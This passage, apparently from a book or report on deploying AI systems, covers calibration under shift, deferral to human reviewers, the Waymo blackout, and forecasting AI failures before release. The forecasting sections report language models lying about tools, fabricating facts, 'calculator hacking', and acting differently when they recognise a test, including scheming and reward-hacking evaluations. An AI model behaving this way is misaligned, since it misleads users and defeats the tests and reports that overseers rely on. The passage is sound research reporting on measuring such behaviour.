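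*Explicit Abstention Knobs* distinguishes two problems with the inputs to models that answer questions about videos. An input can be unfamiliar but still contain the answer, as when the picture is blurred, or it can contain less evidence about the answer. In the second case, the model's confidence should fall even if the input looks familiar. This case could arise in a hospital if a patient's breathing sensor came loose. If the software replaces the missing reading with a normal value, the input will look ordinary and the model may remain just as confident.

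### How far the estimates degrade

A loss of accuracy would do less damage if confidence fell with it, because the system would then pass more cases to people. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* reports that confidence does not fall with accuracy on corrupted images, though it would be expected to. Calibration gets worse as the corruption increases, and under severe shift a model's confidence no longer indicates its accuracy.

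*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reported the first large comparison of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift, when a model receives data unlike its training data. Adjusting the scores after training fell short, while ensembles stayed better calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) partly confirmed this by testing satellite image classifiers on images with added cloud. Temperature scaling, a common adjustment after training, left one model's expected calibration error almost unchanged (0.403 with scaling, 0.400 without) because the correction had been fitted on clear images. Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors. Replacing the final layer with one based on a Gaussian process, a statistical method, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud.

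*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that correction after training improves calibration on familiar or mildly corrupted images but can worsen it under severe shift. Recent models still ended up with smaller calibration errors than older ones. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), image models trained on photographs had an ECE above 55% on sketches, and a method designed for such shifts often reduced it to below 15%. A hospital would still be unlikely to accept probabilities that are wrong by 15 percentage points on average.

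The most dramatic but least typical medical example comes from Eniolade, who trained five models on the records of 400 patients from a hospital in India and applied them to 97 patients in Boston. All five ranked patients perfectly on the Indian test set. In Boston, their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.68 and 0.76, and conformal sets meant to contain the truth for 90% of patients did so for only 21% to 25%. One model gave a single definite answer for every patient and was right for 23.7%, exactly the share of Boston patients who had kidney disease, so it had probably diagnosed the disease in everybody. Eniolade calls this a stress test because seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston and he had to fill them with typical Indian values.

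It is hard to predict how bad the damage will be. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) calibrated models for eight prediction tasks on supply-chain records from the first months of COVID-19 and tested them on later data. All eight tasks went through the same upheaval, but the share of correct sets fell by 0.1 percentage points in one and by 77.1 in another. Standard shift detectors reported a change in all eight, but their readings had almost no relation to the size of the fall.

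Lee found that a model's reliance on its most important input was a better predictor of the fall. The correlation was 0.83 for the kind of model he used, but much weaker for other kinds, including neural networks. The measure also raised false alarms. For example, the model for the task that lost only 0.1 points relied on one input for 43% of its predictive weight. The hospital managers could reasonably ask the developer how much the warning model depends on pulse alone. A high figure would be a reason to test sooner, but a low one would not justify skipping the test.

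### Deciding which cases to pass on

Deferral means that a system passes a case to a person or a simpler rule instead of deciding it. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the statistician C. K. Chow analysed the basic trade-off in 1970. A system that decides fewer cases should make fewer errors on those it decides.

Suppose a calibrated model classifies 1,000 cases, 600 of them with 98% confidence, 300 with 90% and 100 with 60%. It will make about 12 errors in the first group, 30 in the second and 40 in the third. Suppose also that a human reviewer would make 45 errors in the second group and 20 in the third.

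| Cases the model decides | Model's errors | Reviewer's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 82 | 0 | 82 |
| The 900 most confident | 42 | 20 | 62 |
| The 600 most confident | 12 | 65 | 77 |

Deferring 100 cases gives the fewest total errors here. Deferring another 300 lowers the model's error rate to 2% on the cases it keeps, but total errors rise because the reviewer is worse than the model on those 300. A developer who reports only the model's errors will therefore tend to overstate the benefit of deferral. If some errors do more harm than others, the hospital should compare expected harm instead of counting errors, as with the alarm threshold.

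The arithmetic depends on calibration. If the model moves to a new hospital and is right in only 85% of the cases where it reports 98% confidence, it will make 90 errors in those 600 cases instead of 12. The reviewer will see none of these errors, because they are in the cases where the model is most confident.

### Unequal deferral

Passing doubtful cases to people can also make a system less fair. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models that abstained from uncertain cases on five sets of images and texts. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the groups with the worst results gained least. When a model judging whether one sentence follows from another could skip half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points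 to 20. When a model identified hair colour in photographs, abstaining lowered accuracy in the worst group.

The cause is confident mistakes, which often come from shortcuts. In one of the five datasets, the task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It can then be confidently wrong about a patient who has fluid but no tube, perhaps because nobody has treated her yet. Removing low-confidence cases leaves such errors in place and removes some correct answers. When Jones and colleagues used models trained to be about equally accurate in every group, abstaining helped every group. That training requires group labels, which developers often lack.

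Unequal results are not inevitable. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes models that predict how students will answer questions and abstain in 20% of cases. The rate was 19–22% for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender. It varied more by school year, from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. The researchers do not consider this variation unfair, because no group was deferred more often than the difficulty of its cases would suggest. But these figures cover only who was deferred, whereas Jones and colleagues measured how accurate the remaining predictions were. A system could defer equally often for every group and still make confident mistakes more often about one of them.

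Having a case passed to a person can be a disadvantage. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider loan applicants from groups that are rare in a bank's records. A model is more likely to be uncertain about them, so more of them wait for a manual review and depend on the judgement of an individual loan officer. The officer is no better than the model at predicting whether an applicant will repay. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this two-track process risks unlawful discrimination under British law. They prefer a system that shows the officer every prediction and marks the uncertain ones with a yellow flag. They think this is easier to defend legally, though it carries legal risks too, and they accept that nobody knows whether it improves decisions.

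*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* distinguishes two reasons for abstaining that most systems treat as the same. A bank that has records of only five applicants like the present one could look for more data. If it has records of 5,000 and half of them repaid, it has good evidence that neither "will repay" nor "will default" is acceptable for the whole group, and referring each applicant to an officer will not change that.

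### What people do with machine output

Deferral relies on the person deciding a case as well as she would have without the machine. But people tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Research reviewed by Sargeant and colleagues found that adding an explanation makes people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it is correct.

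Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether hiding an AI model's wrong predictions reduces the harm from automation bias. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states to choose treatments in written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, a combination of these or none. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw every prediction. The others saw only the correct ones, and in place of each wrong prediction they saw a message that the model deferred to them.

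| Decisions where the AI was mostly wrong | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a withheld heart failure prediction as a sign that the patient did not have heart failure, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still shown drew clinicians' attention to the other diseases.

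The researchers knew the right answers and used them to withhold every wrong prediction, which no real system could do. The rise in missed treatments therefore came from the clinicians, not from a poor measure of doubt. However, the experiment was an online survey, which puts less pressure on clinicians than a ward does. Withholding wrong predictions made clinicians five points more accurate than showing them did. This was still seven points below their unaided accuracy, though that shortfall was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among the rest. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

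With the warning model, a missed patient is a bad kind of error to encourage because it does far more harm than a false alarm. A message such as "not assessed: check this patient now" might work better than a simple notice that the model has deferred, but the hospital would need to try it with its own nurses.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which operated about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, had programmed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it can safely proceed. The agents give advice and do not drive. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced these confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

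The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's public utilities regulator, some lights went dark as early as noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above usual. Agents fell behind, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back. It resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

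Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted under the regulator's rules as needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic rather than dark signals. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

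The blocked streets put people in danger. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the outage. Staff or emergency workers had to move cars by hand at least 63 times. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, observed that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

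Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo later pointed to the backlog of requests instead. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, argued that the problem was foreseeable, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time."

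Outsiders cannot fully check the account. In January, Waymo's representative refused to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the number three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, its representatives would not say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had reported in February that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If a tenth of the 829 cars had sent requests at once, they would have needed 83 agents.

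### A queue that cannot keep up

An invented example shows how quickly such a system fails. Suppose a company's machines handle 3,000 cases an hour and pass 8% of them, or 240, to human reviewers, who can deal with 300 an hour. If each case were doubtful independently of the others, the number passed on each hour would have a standard deviation of about 15. The reviewers' limit would be four standard deviations above the average, so they would almost never fall behind.

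Then something happens that none of the machines has met before, and the share of doubtful cases rises to 20%. The reviewers now receive 600 cases an hour, so the backlog grows by 300 an hour:

| Hours since the change | Cases waiting | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 600 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 900 | 3 hours |

If conditions return to normal after three hours, the reviewers again have room for only 60 extra cases an hour, so clearing the backlog of 900 takes another 15 hours. With 50% more reviewers, the backlog would still have grown by 150 cases an hour. The reviewers could keep up by spending half as long on each case, but they would have less time to notice a wrong recommendation.

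A company that sized its team by the usual number of requests has overlooked correlated failure. New conditions raise the uncertainty of every machine at once, so all of them refer cases to the same few people, who may also be busier than usual. If an epidemic made patients in all 20 hospitals unlike those in the warning model's training data, the model would send nurses more cases just as the wards filled up.

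Better measures of doubt would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because a model that correctly became less confident would pass more cases to people. The harm then depends on what happens to a case while it waits. A self-driving car that pulls over before asking for help does little harm while it waits, but one that stops in a junction blocks everyone behind it, including ambulances. A hospital could likewise decide in advance that reviewers take the most urgent cases first, and that patients whose cases are not reviewed within 15 minutes go back to ordinary rounds.

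Waymo has since made changes of this kind. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as having a blackout. Waymo said cars in a marked region need not contact an agent at dark lights, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Dropping this human check removes the backlog, and is reasonable if the 7,000 successful crossings show that the cars seldom needed it. Senator Ed Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

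The new instructions cover power cuts, but other events can also affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco again, this time because several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

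## Forecasting behaviour before release

Waymo learned how its cars would cope with a large power cut only when one happened. If developers could forecast such failures, they could fix some before release and warn customers about the rest. They usually base their forecasts on tests, and the most reassuring result is a test with no failures.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

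(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For example, suppose the hospital group's engineers send 300 test alarms to the nurses' screens and all of them arrive. The link could still be losing up to 1% of alarms, or 12 of the 1,200 it carries each month. To lower that upper bound to one lost alarm a month, the engineers would need to send 3,600 test alarms without a failure. A single failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of test alarms.

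In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. There were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. The company would replace the software many times in those years, and strictly speaking each new version would need its own test.

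Trials of a language model are much cheaper, but people use the models so much that very rare failures still matter. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing this at least once in a sample of 1 million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

Suppose a failure occurs in one of every 10 million conversations, and a developer samples one million conversations before release. The developer would miss the failure about nine times out of ten, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day. The developer would need a sample of about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

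All these figures are valid only if the trials resemble real use. If engineers send their 300 test alarms on a quiet afternoon, the results put no bound on the failure rate during a busy night.

### Replaying past conversations

Developers often test language models on prompts chosen for their difficulty. This helps them find failures, but not estimate how common those failures will be in ordinary use. If a model misbehaves on 5% of prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, ordinary users might see the problem every day or almost never.

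In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which starts from ordinary conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of users' messages to the current model, keeping the conversation up to each message and deleting the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
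3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, measure how often it occurs in the replies, and freeze that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The forecasting method was tested on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The test covered 20 categories of behaviour, including hate, harassment, fabricated facts and lying about tools. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and customers who connect the model to their own software. A hospital that builds a GPT model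 into its records system would therefore learn little about its own risk from the results.

Another GPT-5 model graded the replies for both the forecast and the outcome, so some of its mistakes would cancel out in the comparison. If it missed half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast could look accurate even though the true rate of lying was twice the forecast.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance:

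- The simulation would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stayed the same as for the previous model.
- It would be more accurate than OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
- No new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results therefore come from forecasts made without knowledge of the outcomes, but not entirely before release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

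### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers could compare the simulation with the existing tests in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of disallowed content at each of three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and the existing tests did so in seven. The simulation's one error was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted that the rate would fall by a third, but the rate rose by two thirds.

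In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation got the direction right eight times and the existing tests nine times, little better than chance. Small changes matter less, but before a release a developer doesn't know which changes will be large and can go only by the size of the forecast change. In the published figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in about 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them, so a large forecast change is worth investigating.

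OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports that the forecast rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Across three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. Even a crude forecast would correlate well, however, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the previous model's rates.

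The formal test of the first hypothesis also showed no advantage for the simulation. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of incidents. The simulation scored better than a forecast of unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was not better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

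Some forecasts were excellent and others were worse than useless:

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Over 10 million replies, the forecast rate would have meant 170 incidents, while the actual rate would have meant 3,520. Lying about tools, fabricated facts and calculator hacking largely determine the overall score, and without them the two methods score almost the same.

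The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This difference is partly expected, because assuming no change always works well where rates change little. But the simulation also introduced errors into its forecasts for rates that had hardly changed.

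The second hypothesis did better, though the evidence shifted as the researchers revised their work:

| Version of the analysis | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found, disclosed and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had favoured the simulation. Because of this timing, they say nobody should treat the final 0.047 as confirming the hypothesis. OpenAI's summary compares the methods only on changes of at least 1.5 times, and leaves out the finding that the simulation did no better overall than assuming unchanged rates.

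The audit for new misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if it had been run on a simulation of that model. It found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, which fits the third hypothesis. But that conclusion assumes that the audit detects any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and its one success, which was retrospective, is weak evidence for that assumption.

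### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate its replies in conversations users had already had with it. Because the conversations were the same, any difference between the new replies and the originals had to come from the test environment or chance. They then compared the results with GPT-5.4's replies to older conversations from GPT-5.2, which isolated the effect of changed usage.

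The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the real product, and they have since fixed this. That is encouraging because engineers can improve a test environment, but they cannot stop users' behaviour from changing. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, and usage could change far more after the release of a model with new abilities.

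For the typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during those periods. The researchers concluded that it may be better to replay only the most recent conversations.

The managers of the 20 hospitals could likewise use their check on old patient records to forecast about 250 missed patients a month. Chance alone would move the monthly figure by about 22 either way, so a count of 320 after the launch would mean that something else had changed. The managers could not use the replay to predict how nurses would respond to the alarms, because the old records come from wards that had no alarms. Deployment simulation has a similar gap. It replays a single reply, so it does not capture how the user and the new model would then influence each other. In early trials, however, simulating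 several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs that may since have changed. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Another model then tried to identify the real session in pairs of real and simulated ones. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Passing this check shows that a session looks realistic to one model, but it does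 not guarantee that an agent would misbehave at the same rate in simulated and real sessions.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic sample of tasks will mislead if the model acts differently because it recognises a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

Williams and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 recognised that it was being tested. They had a separate copy of the model classify each record as a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for reasoning about how people were overseeing or grading it.

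| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

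The classifier identified ordinary tests almost every time, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. Replayed conversations looked like real ones, since they are real up to the last reply.

A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted. The classifier identified nearly all the scheming tests, but the model mentioned being tested in only about a quarter of them. It might have noticed others without writing it down, so how often it was aware of being tested during a task is unknown. A reply on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* adds that tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspect a test even in real use.

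In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) gave six models long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is checking. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the opposite direction if it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

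A safety test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so a developer cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every test is too optimistic. Removing the clues that reveal a test, as replayed conversations mostly do, seems more promising than estimating the distortion afterwards.

### What outsiders can check

People outside OpenAI would need private conversations to repeat the main study, but OpenAI notes in a companion post that laboratories usually cannot share these with academics or safety organisations. The researchers therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to their release. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models.

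The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is accurate enough to give outsiders a rough warning, but not to settle a close decision. WildChat may also be a worse guide to other companies' models, because its users were talking to older versions of ChatGPT.

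Outsiders also usually lack access to a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to detect deception. Without that reasoning, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's own access may become less useful if future models' reasoning becomes harder to read or if they learn to hide their intentions.

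In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce said its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI. They plan to examine how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and to publish their conclusions. The pilot does not repeat the forecasting study.

### Failures too rare to sample

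OpenAI says deployment simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke failures. An adversarial test can prove that a rare failure is possible, but it cannot measure how often that failure will occur in ordinary use.

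Extrapolation is one way to estimate that frequency. A query that gets a safe answer today may still have a small probability of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025; not the Jones cited earlier on deferral) measures that probability for each test query instead of just recording whether the answer was harmful. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, then look at how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases.

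Let p be the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest of n queries. The researchers found that it roughly follows this pattern:

ln(−ln p) = c − k × ln n

They estimate the constants c and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test. The formula means that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that factor is three quarters:

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p | Chance of harm from the riskiest query |
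|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries, and perhaps seen no harmful answers, could forecast that wider use would include a query with a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, with queries meant to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is useful for deciding whether a danger deserves attention, but with a forecast of 1 in 1,000, the true risk could still be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler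 statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and the researchers did not study cases where this assumption fails. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words.

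Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, addressed this second problem. They altered a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration by giving each answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer in the original model / its probability in the altered model

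Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one, so each harmful answer has a weight of 0.001. If the developer samples 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The developer would probably have seen no harmful answers in 500 samples from the original model. In the experiments, this technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's internal workings.

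The same researchers showed that testing a model once per request can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's smaller models. When it answered each request once, choosing the most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Paraphrasing one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised another model's chance of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. A forecast based on one wording of each request could therefore be badly wrong, even with thousands of sampled answers.

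*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) independently criticises OpenAI's method for losing precision as events become rarer, a limitation OpenAI's researchers also acknowledge. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method concentrates on prompts like those that passed the previous stage, so it can reach extreme cases with as few as 200 trials.

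Eshra and colleagues tested the method on wastefully long or repetitive answers, not dangerous ones. The prompts came from an artificial distribution generated with the help of another model, so they warn against treating the probabilities as forecasts of real use. The probabilities are better suited to comparing models under the same conditions.

Failures that come from a model's new abilities are even harder to forecast. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not trigger such failures, and that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do. If last year's chatbot could not order blood tests, its users had little reason to ask for them, so replaying their conversations, or even a larger sample of them, will reveal little about how the new version orders tests. The developer would have to invent suitable test cases or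 learn from real users, which is one reason to begin with a small release.

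## Releasing in stages

If forecasts miss some of a system's failures, an organisation can still limit how many people those failures affect. In staged deployment, it releases a system to successively larger or more exposed groups and decides between stages whether to continue or stop. A full sequence has five stages:

| Stage | Who bears the risk | What the organisation can learn |
|---|---|---|
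| Silent running beside existing practice | Almost nobody, because staff don't see the outputs | Accuracy on live data |
| Internal use | Employees, and outsiders if the system can act beyond the company | Problems in everyday work |
| Selected outsiders | Chosen customers or partners and the people they serve | Problems in unfamiliar settings |
| A small share of users | Perhaps one user in a hundred | How ordinary people respond |
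| Everyone | All users and anyone their use affects | Rare and slow effects |

Few organisations go through all five stages. The hospital group, which is buying a finished model, might run it silently, then switch it on in one hospital, then in four, then in all 20. For models that help doctors choose heart drugs, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds a randomised trial against ordinary prescribing before general use.

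### What a gate needs

A gate is the point between two stages where someone decides whether to continue. An effective gate needs a measure of what could go wrong, a threshold set beforehand, and a person with the power to stop the release.

The threshold has to be set before the results come in, because people who have spent months on a launch can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing result. If managers expect the warning model to catch 20 of 25 deteriorating patients and it catches 16, someone will defend the result by pointing out that the nurses' night rounds would have caught only 15.

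Software can apply some thresholds automatically. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a "canary" release, in which a company gradually gives a new version to more users. If a measure such as the number of data-leak alerts jumps, the software restores the old version.

Other decisions need a person, and it matters who. *AI Application Operations* (2026) ties the decision to accountability for business results, which gives the person deciding a reason not to stop. A version of Anthropic's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) leaves the final decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who must inform the board before going ahead. This makes clear who decides, but a chief executive also answers for revenue. The hospital group could let a senior nurse in each hospital switch off the model without asking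 the managers.

### Silent running

In a silent trial, also called shadow deployment, the model processes live cases but nobody acts on its outputs. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a Toronto children's hospital. The model examined ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which children would need surgery. On held-back images from the original collection, it had an AUC of 0.90. On live cases between August and December 2020, it marked every kidney as needing surgery, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

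The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had more obstructions on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. Because the researchers had found this fix using the same cases, they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUC was about 0.91. The model still wrongly flagged nearly half the kidneys that did not need surgery.

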